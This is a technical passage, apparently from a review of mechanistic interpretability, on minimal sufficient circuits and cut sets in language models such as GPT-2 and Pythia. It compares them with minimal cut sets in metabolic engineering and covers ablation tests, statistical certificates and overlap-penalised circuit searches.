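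No subset lowered the margin by half, and none flipped an answer, so Yavuz counted the minimal sets that achieved at least half of the full group's effect. Each question had between 15 and 306 such sets, and eight of the ten questions had at least two sets with no neurons in common. A set's effect was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' individual effects. The group is therefore a real counterpart of the twelve-contributor model, although its neurons contribute unequally, and the same neuron was the strongest for all ten questions.

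The group was convincing by the usual standards, since it beat random neurons and its effects carried over to rephrased questions and ten new ones. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were almost the same for every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 compared with a typical size of 2.53. Setting them to zero had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, but there was no sign that this removed any information about Paris.

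The minimal sets, of which there are up to 306, are therefore different ways to remove half of a constant. They are valid under zero ablation, but replacing the neurons' activations with those from other questions has almost no effect. Comparing selected neurons with random ones cannot reveal this, because random neurons have little effect under either kind of replacement. Yavuz recommends a second control that uses activations from other inputs.

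In the riddle experiment, by contrast, activations from other riddles disrupted the answer, and the selected neurons affected other riddles much less than the riddle they were selected for.

### Sets of heads that carry an answer

He and colleagues returned to the IOI task. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name occurs twice, so that one calls for "Mary" and the other for "John". They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the outputs of a chosen set of attention heads with those heads' outputs on the second. They did this only at the last token, where the model predicts the next word. They counted a set as sufficient if the replacement made the model prefer the second prompt's answer on more than 90% of prompt pairs.

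This is weaker than being a sufficient subnetwork, because the rest of the model keeps running and can respond to the replaced heads. In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set has three heads, all from the group of four that steers the Name Movers away from the repeated name. The set doesn't include the Name Movers, which come later in the model and copy the other name once the steering changes, without any direct intervention. Replacing these three heads is enough to control the model's answer, but the published IOI circuit of 26 heads describes much more of the mechanism.

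The exhaustive test covered GPT-2 small and five other models with the same architecture. Those five share a training recipe and differ from each other only in their random seed. In each model, He and colleagues took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 prompt pairs, for a total of 33.6 million interventions per model. Every model had exactly one smallest sufficient set among its 14 heads. This set contained three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models.

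They also tested every head and all 10,296 pairs among the 144 heads of each model. In each of the five seed models, the sufficient pair was the only one in the whole model. In GPT-2 small no pair sufficed, so three is the smallest possible size, but the set of three has been shown to be unique only among the 14 selected heads, and the full model has 487,344 sets of three.

Here too, the size of the smallest set depends on the threshold. The three heads in GPT-2 small succeeded on 90.5% of prompt pairs, so a threshold of 91% would rule them out and the smallest set would have four heads. In the seed models, the best pair's success rate ranged from 90.5% to 97.5%.

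He and colleagues then looked at ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a language model that also has 144 heads. The runs differ only in their random seed, which affects the initial weights and the order of the training data. For each of four tasks, this table gives the number of runs whose smallest known sufficient set had each size:

| Task | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads | 12 heads | More than 12 |
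|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject–verb agreement ("is" or "are") | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pronoun gender ("she" or "he") | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pair) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

For IOI, the sizes up to three are exact, because He and colleagues tested all the smaller sets. The set of five is the smallest that a search found. No pair works in that run, but a set smaller than five may exist. For the other tasks, they tested each head individually but relied on a search for larger sets, so smaller sets than those found may exist.

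All ten runs do IOI with 91% to 99% accuracy, but accuracy is a poor predictor of the size of the set. One run with 98.6% accuracy needs three heads, while another with 97.9% needs only one. The best single head succeeds on 99.4% of prompt pairs in one run and on 23.6% in another.

The set can also change during training. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the final step, 143,000. Over that period, the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest known set grew from one head to five, changing size twelve times.

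Some changes in the size of the smallest set mean very little. In one of the GPT-2-type models, the best pair's success rate at successive checkpoints over the last half of training was 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3%. With a threshold of 95%, the smallest set goes from two heads to three and back to two, although the pair's performance barely changes. The fall from 93% to 29% in Pythia is much larger, and is better evidence that the model changed how it does the task.

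### One smallest set, many minimal ones

A model can have a unique smallest circuit and still have many larger minimal ones. In the five-component example, {e} is the only smallest circuit, but there are four larger minimal circuits.

The imbalance can be much greater. Suppose that 14 heads add to a score and a set needs 10 points to pass. Two heads, p and q, contribute 5 points each, and the other twelve contribute 1 point each. The minimal sufficient sets are:

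| Minimal sufficient set | Number of such sets |
|---|---|
| p and q | 1 |
| p and five of the small heads | 792 |
| q and five of the small heads | 792 |
| Ten of the small heads | 66 |

The model has 1,651 minimal sufficient sets, and {p, q} is the unique smallest. Ablating both heads would leave the other twelve with 12 points, which is still enough for the behaviour. Each smallest cut has five heads: p, q and any three of the others.

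The results for the GPT-2-type models are compatible with either situation. Counting the sufficient sets of each size would help to tell the two apart. In a seed model, the sufficient pair belongs to 12 of the 364 sets of three heads. If more than 12 sets of three are sufficient, at least one of them does not contain the pair. That set must be minimal, because no single head and no other pair is sufficient. This check works whether or not the test is monotone, and the exhaustive tables already contain the data needed for it.

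The unique set in GPT-2 small also does not conflict with the two low-overlap IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found in the same model. Those circuits are much larger, consist of edges rather than heads, and passed a different test.

### One witness or every smaller set

Testing every subset is possible only for a small group of components and a fixed list of prompts. For larger models, He et al. ask how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about circuit size with a known risk of error. Saying that the smallest sufficient set has three heads means both that some set of three heads is sufficient and that no smaller set is, and these two claims need very different amounts of evidence.

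The first claim is that three heads suffice. One working set, which He and colleagues call a witness, is enough to prove this, and it does not matter how the researcher found the set or how many others exist. The second claim is that no smaller set suffices. Proving it requires ruling out every head on its own and every pair, because a single counterexample would refute it.

To test such claims, He and colleagues use what they call a certificate. This is a rule for running interventions on new prompts until the evidence is strong enough, with at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. For the claim that some set suffices, the cost depends mainly on how far the witness's success rate is above the threshold. If the threshold is τ and the witness exceeds it by a small gap Δ, the average number of interventions must be at least about

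2τ(1 − τ) × ln(20) / Δ²

The 20 comes from the 5% risk of error. With a threshold of 90%, the formula gives about 5,400 interventions for a gap of one percentage point and about 21,600 for half a point, so halving the gap quadruples the number required. GPT-2 small's three heads exceed the threshold by only half a point, and confirming that three heads suffice took a median of 93,916 interventions. In the seed model whose best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, confirming the corresponding claim took 391.

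Researchers usually estimate success rates on a fixed batch of prompts and report any set whose estimate passes. When they compare many sets, an insufficient one may pass by chance. When the best set's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method still wrongly reported a sufficient set 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

The amount of testing needed to show that no smaller set suffices depends more on the number of sets than on the gap between their success rates and the threshold, because most sets are far below the threshold. A set that succeeds at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures in a row are enough to rule a set out. This standard does not have to become stricter as the number of sets grows, because if the claim is false, some particular set is sufficient, and the certificate can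 be wrong only if that set fails its test.

He and colleagues applied this method to seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. They wrote down each claim that some set suffices, along with its expected cost, before testing it. One of the tasks was to name a country's capital, and Qwen2.5 0.5B, a model with 336 attention heads, gave these results:

| Claim | Sets to rule out | Interventions |
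|---|---|---|
| Some set of three heads suffices | None | 100 |
| No single head suffices | 336 | 800 |
| No pair of heads suffices | 56,280 | 114,148 |

Together, the three claims establish that the smallest set has exactly three heads. Across all the models and tasks, ruling out single heads took between 672 and 2,560 interventions, and ruling out pairs took between about 110,000 and 330,000. He and colleagues established the exact size of the smallest set in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For naming capitals, the smallest set has three heads in the Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters but two in the one with 1.5 billion, although all three models answer at least 99.9% of the questions correctly.

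Checking a witness takes few interventions, but that count excludes the ones used to find it. The searches and preliminary estimates used about 8 million interventions, compared with about 340,000 for the 220 certificates that a set suffices. The search and estimation interventions each took less compute because they reused stored activations.

The number of interventions needed rises steeply with the size of the sets being tested. Showing that no set of three heads works in Qwen2.5 0.5B would require ruling out 6,265,840 sets, which would take about 12.5 million interventions at two per set. Showing that a known set of three is the only one of its size would take almost as many.

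Checking that a particular set is minimal takes far fewer tests, because only its own subsets matter. A set of three heads has six non-empty proper subsets, namely three single heads and three pairs. Showing that it is also a smallest set requires ruling out all 56,616 single heads and pairs in the model.

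## Searching for alternative circuits in large networks

Testing every subset is feasible for a dozen or so heads, but a published circuit in a language model can have hundreds of edges, chosen from tens of thousands. At this scale, researchers run a circuit search several times and compare the results. They can change a detail that should not matter, such as the random seed, or penalise the reuse of edges. If two searches return circuits with little in common, the model may have two routes to the answer, but the search method or the type of ablation may also have produced the difference.

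### Repeating a search

Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, changing only the order in which it considered the heads within each layer. These heads work in parallel, so no order is more correct than another. When ACDC replaced the values carried by removed edges with values from other inputs, the circuits averaged 353 edges and 91% accuracy. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run, 174 appeared in every run. Under zero ablation, the circuits were larger, averaging 2,195 edges, and varied more. Of the 6,951 edges that appeared in at least one run, 302 appeared in every run.

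Chen and colleagues also found different circuits when they changed only the names in the sentences and reran edge attribution patching, although a model should need the same reasoning for John and Mary as for Alice and Bob. Those circuits performed the task poorly, however, so they are weak evidence of how many good circuits exist.

Edge Pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, gave better circuits. Chen and colleagues ran it with two losses. One only rewarded the right answer, while the other required the circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every token. They used IOI and the Docstring task, in which the model fills in an argument's name in the documentation of a Python function:

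| Task | What the circuit had to match | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Right answer only | 6.4% | 320 | 98.7% |
| IOI | Full distribution | 34.0% | 499 | 97.0% |
| Docstring | Right answer only | 10.9% | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Docstring | Full distribution | 34.4% | 3,428 | 88.3% |

Larger circuits overlap more by chance, but that accounts for only a few percentage points here. A more likely reason is that accuracy is the more permissive test.

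*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* traces some of the variation to the edge scores that searches rely on. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it measured the exact effect of ablating each edge on each sentence. Across sentences, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half the mean, so an edge that matters a lot in one sentence may matter much less in another. With edge attribution patching, which only estimates these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

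The study then reran a refined version of that method, EAP-IG, on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. Each version contained sentences drawn at random from the original, with some repeated and others left out. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two circuits was 56%. It was 79% for fresh datasets from the same source and 80% for paraphrased prompts. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes clustered around several values, which suggests that the search was switching between a few distinct circuits.

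But many of these circuits were not sufficient. Those from the resampled datasets disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, the study found IOI circuits with as little as 7% overlap, but they had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs. Circuits that fail this often are not alternative ways to do the task. The study's advice to report the average overlap under resampling is still useful, because it shows readers whether a published circuit is one of many that the same search might have returned.

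### A penalty for reusing edges

To search for differences deliberately, Chen and colleagues added an overlap penalty to DiscoGP, the method that Yu and colleagues developed to find sheaves. DiscoGP gives each edge e an adjustable number l_e and converts it into a probability:

σ(l_e) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l_e))

(The e in the exponent is the usual mathematical constant.) At each training step, the method switches every edge on or off at random with its current probability, sets the signals on the "off" edges to zero, runs the model, and adjusts the numbers to reduce this loss:

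L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap(R)

The weights λ determine how much each term counts:

- **L_fidelity** is low when the circuit gives the right answers.
- **L_sparsity** is the sum of σ(l_e) over all edges, divided by the number of edges |E|. It equals the expected share of edges that are on, so it favours small circuits.
- **L_complete** is high when the rest of the model can still do the task, so it favours circuits whose removal stops the behaviour.
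- **L_overlap(R)** is the sum of σ(l_e) over the edges in R, also divided by |E|, where R contains the edges that earlier searches selected.

Keeping a new edge adds λ_s/|E| to the loss, while keeping one used in an earlier run adds (λ_s + λ_o)/|E| because of the overlap penalty. The search can still reuse an edge if doing so reduces the other terms by enough, so if an edge keeps returning across runs, the search could not replace it without increasing those terms by more than the overlap penalty.

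Chen and colleagues used this method to find the two perfect IOI circuits mentioned earlier. Circuit A has 1,158 edges and circuit B has 1,289, but they share only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other benchmarks, mostly tests of grammar, the overlap between a pair of circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and the circuits' accuracy ranged from 91% to 100%.

Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. For IOI, two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges. A and B share twice as many, and they are the pair with the lowest overlap. In a separate series of 20 penalised searches, the first two circuits overlapped by 12.9%, compared with 18.5% for the first two found by changing only the random seed.

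The circuits look more alike when compared by their heads, MLPs and the inputs to these than by the edges between them. Circuit A uses 68% of these units and circuit B uses 73%. Their overlap is 64%, compared with about 54% for random choices. The two circuits therefore connect many of the same parts in different ways.

The longer series gave these results:

| IOI searches | Average edges | Average accuracy | Edges in all 20 circuits | Edges in at least one |
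|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | 987 | 99.95% | 20 | 6,560 |
| Different seeds and overlap penalty | 929 | 99.59% | 11 | 7,382 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core. Only 11 of the 7,382 edges found across all the circuits (0.15%) appear in every circuit. This ratio exaggerates the differences, though, because each new run can only shrink the set of shared edges and enlarge the total.

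The circuits still overlap far more than they would by chance. If each of the 20 searches had picked 929 edges at random, the union would contain about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as it does, and the chance of even one edge appearing in all 20 circuits would be negligible. The number of common edges fell to 11 at the sixteenth run and stayed there for the last four, although the penalty discouraged their reuse. In a second model, Pythia-160m, 39 edges appeared in all 20 penalised runs, with an average accuracy of 80%.

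### What completeness implies about the overlap

When Chen and colleagues removed A from GPT-2 small, the rest of the model chose the right name in 46.2% of sentences, and when they removed B, it did so in 45.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so both circuits are nearly complete in the sense defined earlier.

Under a monotone test, two complete circuits must share at least one component. The same reasoning shows that neither A nor B can work without the 96 edges they share, which make up about 8% of each circuit. Deleting these edges from B leaves only edges outside A, all of which belong to the subnetwork that scored 46.2%. Since that larger subnetwork fails, what remains of B must fail too. The same argument applies to A.

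Chen and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, which follows from the published numbers only if the test is monotone. Deleting the 96 edges from each circuit could check it. If either circuit still worked, the test would not be monotone. If both failed, it would be misleading to describe A and B as two independent mechanisms.

This conflict is present in the loss. L_complete favours circuits that block every route through the model, which forces them to overlap, while L_overlap penalises overlap. The 4.1% is therefore a compromise between the two penalties, and two sufficient circuits may be able to overlap less. A search for separate routes would drop the completeness term.

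### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues also tested the 11 edges that all 20 circuits share. With everything else set to zero, these edges still produced the right name in over 90% of sentences. So although the whole circuits overlap little, at a threshold of 90% they all contain the same 11-edge circuit. Each circuit has over 900 edges, most of which either raise the accuracy from about 90% to nearly 100% or do nothing.

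An exhaustive search of the 11 edges found a circuit with just three, which is right 86.7% of the time. They form a single path:

- e₁ runs from the input to the first MLP.
- e₂ runs from that MLP to the value input of one attention head, number 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0).
- e₃ runs from that head to the output.

The head's query and key inputs receive only zeros, so it attends equally to all positions. Wang and colleagues identified this head as one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the scores of names they attend to. If it does the same here, the score of the name that occurs twice falls further than that of the name that occurs once, so the correct name has the higher score. The circuit would then solve IOI by penalising the more frequent name, without using the sentence's structure.

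This explanation is an inference from the wiring and the head's known role, not a published result. If it is right, zero ablation makes a head that normally works against the right answer produce it instead. The 20 larger circuits seem to depend on the same path, since deleting the three edges from them lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%.

### The three edges as a cut problem

Chen and colleagues then removed the three edges from the full model, leaving everything else in place:

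| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. Cut sets give a fuller reading, which is not in their paper. If a subnetwork needs 80% accuracy to pass, removing any one of the edges e₁, e₂ and e₃ does not stop the behaviour, but removing any two does. The minimal cut sets within this group are therefore the pairs {e₁, e₂}, {e₁, e₃} and {e₂, e₃}, and each edge is 2-essential in Imielinski and Belta's terms.

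Each of the three edges must also do something useful outside the path, which is possible because the MLP and the head both have many other connections. If the edges worked only as links in one path, removing any one would break it and removing a second would make no further difference, which is not what happens.

If the test is monotone, the table also gives a lower bound on the number of circuits. Every sufficient subnetwork must contain at least one edge from each of the three pairs, and therefore at least two of the three edges. The model still works without e₁, so it has a minimal sufficient subnetwork that contains e₂ and e₃ but not e₁. The same reasoning gives one without e₂ and another without e₃. The three-edge circuit is also minimal, because on its own it fails if the path breaks. GPT-2 small therefore has at least four minimal sufficient subnetworks for IOI under this test.

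A measure from neuroscience captures the difference between this pattern and a chain. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, study simulations of the fruit fly's nervous system built from connectomes, which are maps of the connections between neurons. For two neurons i and j, they compare the damage D from removing both with the damage from removing each:

γ = D(neither) + D(both) − D(i) − D(j)

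A positive γ means that removing both members of a pair does more damage than the two separate removals added together, as with backups. A negative γ means that one removal already does most of the damage, as in a chain. In a published 148-neuron circuit for walking, the strongest interaction had a γ of −0.89. With damage measured as lost accuracy, γ is about 68 percentage points for every pair of the three edges in GPT-2 small. Interacting pairs can be hard to find by chance. In the walking circuit, 24 random pairs of neurons all had a γ of exactly zero.

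The damaged model's accuracy of 31% is well below the 50% expected from guessing. It picks the repeated name in about 69% of sentences, so removing two edges has reversed its preference but has not erased the information about which name occurs twice. It is unclear why all three pairs have almost the same effect. Repeating the test with the edges set to averages, or to values from other sentences, would show whether the result depends on setting them to zero.

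### Splitting the task by template

When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges from the search, DiscoGP found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They then split the sentences by the order of the names. In the ABBA template, the correct name comes first ("Mary and John went out; John gave a drink to"), while in the BABA template it comes second ("John and Mary went out; John gave a drink to"). For each template, they found circuits that worked well without any of the three edges and used less than 3.5% of the model.

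They take this as evidence that the three edges look indispensable only because IOI combines two tasks. But each template is also much easier than the full task. A circuit that always outputs the first name gets every ABBA sentence right and every BABA sentence wrong. Finding a circuit for one template therefore does not show that the model has another way to identify the indirect object.

Under a monotone test, if one circuit works for ABBA and another for BABA, and neither contains the three edges, their union would work for the whole task without those edges. DiscoGP found no circuit that does this, so either the search missed it or the two circuits interfere with each other. Interference would be unsurprising if one favours the first name and the other favours the second.

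### One mechanism, sampled many times

Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret such variation differently, arguing that many different circuits can be interchangeable samples of one mechanism. In their copying study, described earlier, circuits differed between word-frequency bands.

The differences were small compared with the noise in the search. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two from different bands by 36.6%. Edges found in only one band were especially unstable. Across the five models, only about 1% of them appeared in all three runs for that band.

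Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested these band-specific edges by adding those for one band to the core of edges found in all five groups of inputs, and measuring the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. In the largest model, the gain was 75.6 percentage points on the edges' own band and 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 point. In all five models, the gain on other bands was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. The band-specific edges had 0% accuracy without the core.

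The core therefore needs some of these edges, but many different sets of them can meet that need, and the search finds a different set each time. This resembles the earlier invented models in which several components can perform the same step or add to the same score.

A negative result is convincing only if the method could have found a difference, so the same study tested its method on small transformers trained on a task with two known routes. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall an answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall relied on MLPs. Circuits for the same route overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for circuits for different routes. Edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other, so the method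 can detect two mechanisms when they serve different inputs.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because in three of the five models the swap worked best at the last layer, where the answer is largely determined. Two different routes to the same final representation would also produce this result.

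The transfer tests are similarly limited because they check whether a circuit is specialised for certain inputs, not whether the model has more than one route. In a model with two identical chains, a circuit made of either chain would work on every band, so the tests would not reveal the second route.

### Degeneracy

Following Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001), biologists use the term "degeneracy" for different structures that perform the same function, as when a cell can make the same product through different reactions. In strict redundancy, by contrast, the parts are copies of one another.

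Bayat Makou and colleagues borrow the idea but distinguish three reasons why circuits might vary:

- The search is unstable and returns different edges when rerun under the same conditions.
- Several minimal subnetworks perform the same function, and the search picks one of them.
- The model has several independent pathways, which is the closest match to degeneracy in biology.

They report direct evidence for instability and for multiple subnetworks. Their results are compatible with independent pathways but do not establish them. They note that evidence specific to independent pathways would require ablating several circuits.

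Some of their results are evidence against fully separate pathways. Removing a circuit's edges from the model left 0% accuracy in 69 of the 75 cases and at most 0.44% in the rest. These circuits are therefore nearly complete, like those of Chen and colleagues, and under a monotone test no two of them can be disjoint. The two groups disagree about whether to speak of one mechanism or many, but in both studies the circuits differ in most of their edges and share a small part that they seem to need.

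### Keeping only the stable components

Another approach is to run many searches and keep the components they consistently find. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a mathematical guarantee. The method randomly deletes examples from the dataset, runs a circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component in the certified circuit if the component appears in more than a fraction τ of the resulting circuits, and rules it out if it is absent from more than a fraction τ. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out.

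The guarantee covers changes to the dataset. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r examples, and each run deletes an example with probability p. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all r affected examples, and the change then makes no difference. The change can therefore shift a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ stays above one half as long as

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the right side is 0.55. One change satisfies the condition (0.6 > 0.55), but two do not (0.6² = 0.36). More of the data can be deleted when the dataset is larger, so the guarantee can cover more changes, up to 59 in one experiment. The method estimates the vote shares from a sample of runs, and the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

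For IOI in GPT-2 small, the uncertified search needed 30% of the model's edges to reach 100% accuracy. The certified circuit reached the same accuracy with 12.9%, or 58% fewer edges. On the Greater-Than task, the reduction was 75%. Many of the edges an ordinary search keeps therefore depend on which examples are in the dataset.

However, a stable circuit need not be the only one. If every run returns the same one of two identical chains, the method would certify that chain and exclude the other, which works equally well. If small changes in the data affect which chain the search returns, each might appear in half the runs. The method would then abstain on both, and the certified circuit would contain neither. Voting removes noise from one search method, but it can also remove real alternatives. Keeping only the edges that appear in most runs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend, has the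 same weakness.

Mahdavi and colleagues instead propose reporting how many sufficient sets exist at each size, how much they overlap, and which neurons most of them contain. They also report how the collection of sufficient sets changes with the permitted error. In their walking simulation, when they allowed a loss of 0.05 in the walking score, there was no other known sufficient set of similar size to the 148-neuron circuit. When they allowed a loss of 0.10, other sets of 148 or 149 neurons were also sufficient.

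### Telling alternatives from artefacts

Several experiments could show why two circuits have little overlap. Each of these starts with two circuits, A and B, that pass the same faithfulness test:

| Possible explanation | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable or useless edges hide a shared core | Shrink both circuits until no edge can go, then compare them | The overlap rises |
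| Both circuits depend on a shared part | Delete the shared edges from each | Both fail |
| A circuit fits only the sentences used in the search | Test it on new sentences and on each template | Accuracy drops |
| The ablation creates the circuit | Repeat with averages and with values from other inputs | The circuit fails or changes its role |
| The model has two separate routes | Remove A, then B, then both | The behaviour survives either removal but not both |

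More than one explanation can be true of the same pair. For the IOI circuits, the 11-edge core supports the first explanation, and the completeness results support the second if the test is monotone. The results count against two separate routes, because removing either A or B alone stops the behaviour.

That last experiment needs a control, because removing a circuit of 1,000 edges might disrupt the model so badly that an intact second route cannot work. One control is to remove 1,000 other edges from the same layers instead. Another is to test the model on an unrelated task after removing the circuit. If removing the other edges does as much damage, or if the model also fails the unrelated task, the experiment gives little evidence about whether a second route exists.

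## Specifying and computing a cut that disables a behaviour

A researcher has to decide what a cut must achieve before searching for one. A useful cut stops one behaviour and leaves others intact. Removing a circuit of 1,000 edges can stop a behaviour just by breaking the model, as deleting the final layer would.

Metabolic engineers first defined a minimal cut set in 2004, specifying only the reactions to stop. Later definitions added functions to preserve, other kinds of intervention, and a penalty for each intervention.

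### The parts of a specification

A full specification has five parts. The entries here are examples:

| Part | In a cell | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Making an unwanted product | Finishing IOI sentences with the right name |
| Protected behaviour | Growing, or making a second product | Choosing the right verb form |
| Permitted interventions | Deleting genes | Setting attention heads to zero |
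| Cost of each intervention | Laboratory work | Damage to other tasks |
| Inputs on which the target must fail | The nutrients available | Every sentence in a test set |

In metabolism, the target can be any set of flows defined by linear inequalities. For a network where reaction R9 exports an unwanted product, Klamt and colleagues write the target as r9 ≥ 1. The choice of 1 is arbitrary if the model has no fixed limits on the rates, because all the rates in a flow can then be scaled up or down together. A cut that blocks r9 ≥ 1 therefore also blocks every smaller positive rate.

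A language model has no such scaling, so the threshold matters. With a pass mark of 80%, removing any two of the three edges that Chen and colleagues studied counts as stopping IOI in GPT-2 small, but the model still chooses the right name in 31% of sentences. Someone who wants it to choose the right name in at most 1% of sentences needs to lower the pass mark, so that a subnetwork passes if it is right more than 1% of the time. Smaller subnetworks can pass that test, so there may be many more routes to block.

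Specifying the permitted interventions rules out cuts that cannot be carried out. In the network just mentioned, deleting R9 would stop the export, but this may be impossible in a real cell because many substances leave by diffusion, which no gene deletion prevents.

A cut computed for one nutrient may not work for another, because the inputs affect which routes exist. In *In silico profiling of Escherichia coli and Saccharomyces cerevisiae as terpenoid factories*, Gruchattka, Hädicke and colleagues (2013) counted 9,844 elementary modes in a model of yeast growing on glucose and 2,648,133 in the same model on glycerol.

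### Protecting a second behaviour

A constrained cut set blocks the target and leaves at least one way to perform the protected function. In Klamt and colleagues' example network, eight minimal cut sets block the unwanted product, but only four of them are allowed when a second product has to remain possible. Blocking the uptake of the raw material is ruled out because neither product can be made without it. The four that remain are the export reaction R9 and three pairs of reactions. If R9 cannot be blocked, only the three pairs are left.

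The same thing happens in the five-component example, where the minimal cuts are {a, b, e} and {c, d, e}. If we add a component f, and a protected behaviour needs f and either c or d, then ablating {c, d, e} would destroy that behaviour. This leaves {a, b, e} as the only minimal cut allowed.

Now suppose that the protected behaviour also needs at least one of a and b. Then {a, b, e} fails too, and no allowed cut exists. Ablating more components cannot help, because under a monotone test further ablations never restore the protected behaviour.

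This example suggests a general rule, which follows from the definitions when both tests are monotone. An allowed cut exists exactly when the protected behaviour has a minimal sufficient subnetwork P that cannot perform the target behaviour:

- If there is such a P, ablating everything outside it stops the target and keeps the protected behaviour.
- If some allowed cut exists, the components it leaves behind contain a minimal sufficient subnetwork for the protected behaviour. They cannot perform the target, so neither can that subnetwork.

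In the impossible case, the protected behaviour has four minimal sufficient subnetworks: {f, a, c}, {f, a, d}, {f, b, c} and {f, b, d}. Each contains a pair, such as {a, c}, that is sufficient for the target behaviour.

The rule gives a quick first check. A researcher can find one circuit for the protected behaviour, ablate everything else and see whether the target behaviour survives. If the target behaviour is gone, an allowed cut exists, and the researcher then has to make it smaller. If it survives, repeating the check with another circuit for the protected behaviour may give a different result.

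Monotonicity also means that every minimal constrained cut is an ordinary minimal cut, so we could compute all the minimal cuts and then discard those that do too much damage. According to Klamt and colleagues, discarding them during the computation is often faster. When Berge's algorithm reaches {c, d} in the example, it can drop that candidate immediately, because every larger set containing {c, d} also destroys the protected behaviour.

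Engineers mainly use constrained cuts to make a cell's growth depend on making a desired product. The target is every flow that yields too little of the product, and the protected function is growth with an adequate yield. Gruchattka and colleagues used this method to look for ways to make *E. coli* and yeast produce terpenoids, a family of plant compounds that includes the malaria drug artemisinin. In their models, they found several sets of knockouts that would force a growing cell to exceed any terpenoid yield published at the time. The method lists all the equivalent strategies, so an engineer can choose the easiest to carry out.

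In metabolism, a constrained cut ensures only that some flow with the protected function remains possible, and the cell might not use it. A neural network needs a stronger guarantee, because an ablated language model has to perform the protected behaviour when it runs.

### Failing on some inputs or on every input

Suppose that a task has two inputs. Component a or e can handle input 1, and b or e can handle input 2. A researcher who wants to stop the task could mean two things:

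| Requirement | Subnetworks the cut must hit | Minimal cuts |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails on at least one input | Those that handle both inputs: {e}, {a, b} | {a, e}, {b, e} |
| The model fails on both inputs | Those that handle either input: {a}, {b}, {e} | {a, b, e} |

Ablating {a, e} breaks input 1 and leaves input 2 intact, because b still handles it.

This distinction follows from the definitions and is not a published result about circuits, but it affects how to use the duality between circuits and cuts. Researchers usually search for a circuit that performs a whole task. Converting a complete list of such circuits gives cuts that stop the model from performing the whole task, which may only mean that it fails on one input or drops from 91% accuracy to 89%. Stopping the behaviour on every input requires the subnetworks that are sufficient for each input separately. There are usually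 more of these to block, so the cut is the same size or larger.

The usual whole-task test is right for the protected behaviour, because the model should keep working on all the protected inputs. A specification requires the target behaviour to fail on every input in one list and the protected behaviour to succeed on every input in another.

The some-input guarantee can be weak. In the certified circuits of Hadad and colleagues, a cut makes the test fail if the output moves by more than the tolerance for just one image and one set of replacement values, so the network might still classify every image correctly.

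A verification program could check the stronger claim with a different query, namely whether the ablated network still classifies any image in the region correctly. If the program proves that no such image exists, the cut works throughout the region. The replacement values should be fixed for this query, for example at zero, because if the removed neurons could take any value in a range, some combination of values might produce the right answer by itself.

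### When the removable unit is not the working unit

Biologists compute cuts as sets of reactions, but in the laboratory they delete genes. Genes and reactions do not match one to one, because some enzymes need the products of several genes, several enzymes can each catalyse the same reaction (isozymes), and some enzymes catalyse several reactions.

Machado, Herrgård and Rocha (2016), in *Stoichiometric Representation of Gene–Protein–Reaction Associations*, measured how much this matters in a model of *E. coli*. More than one enzyme can catalyse the reaction in 31% of cases, and in 72% at least one of the enzymes also catalyses other reactions. Four genes take part in nearly 250 transport reactions.

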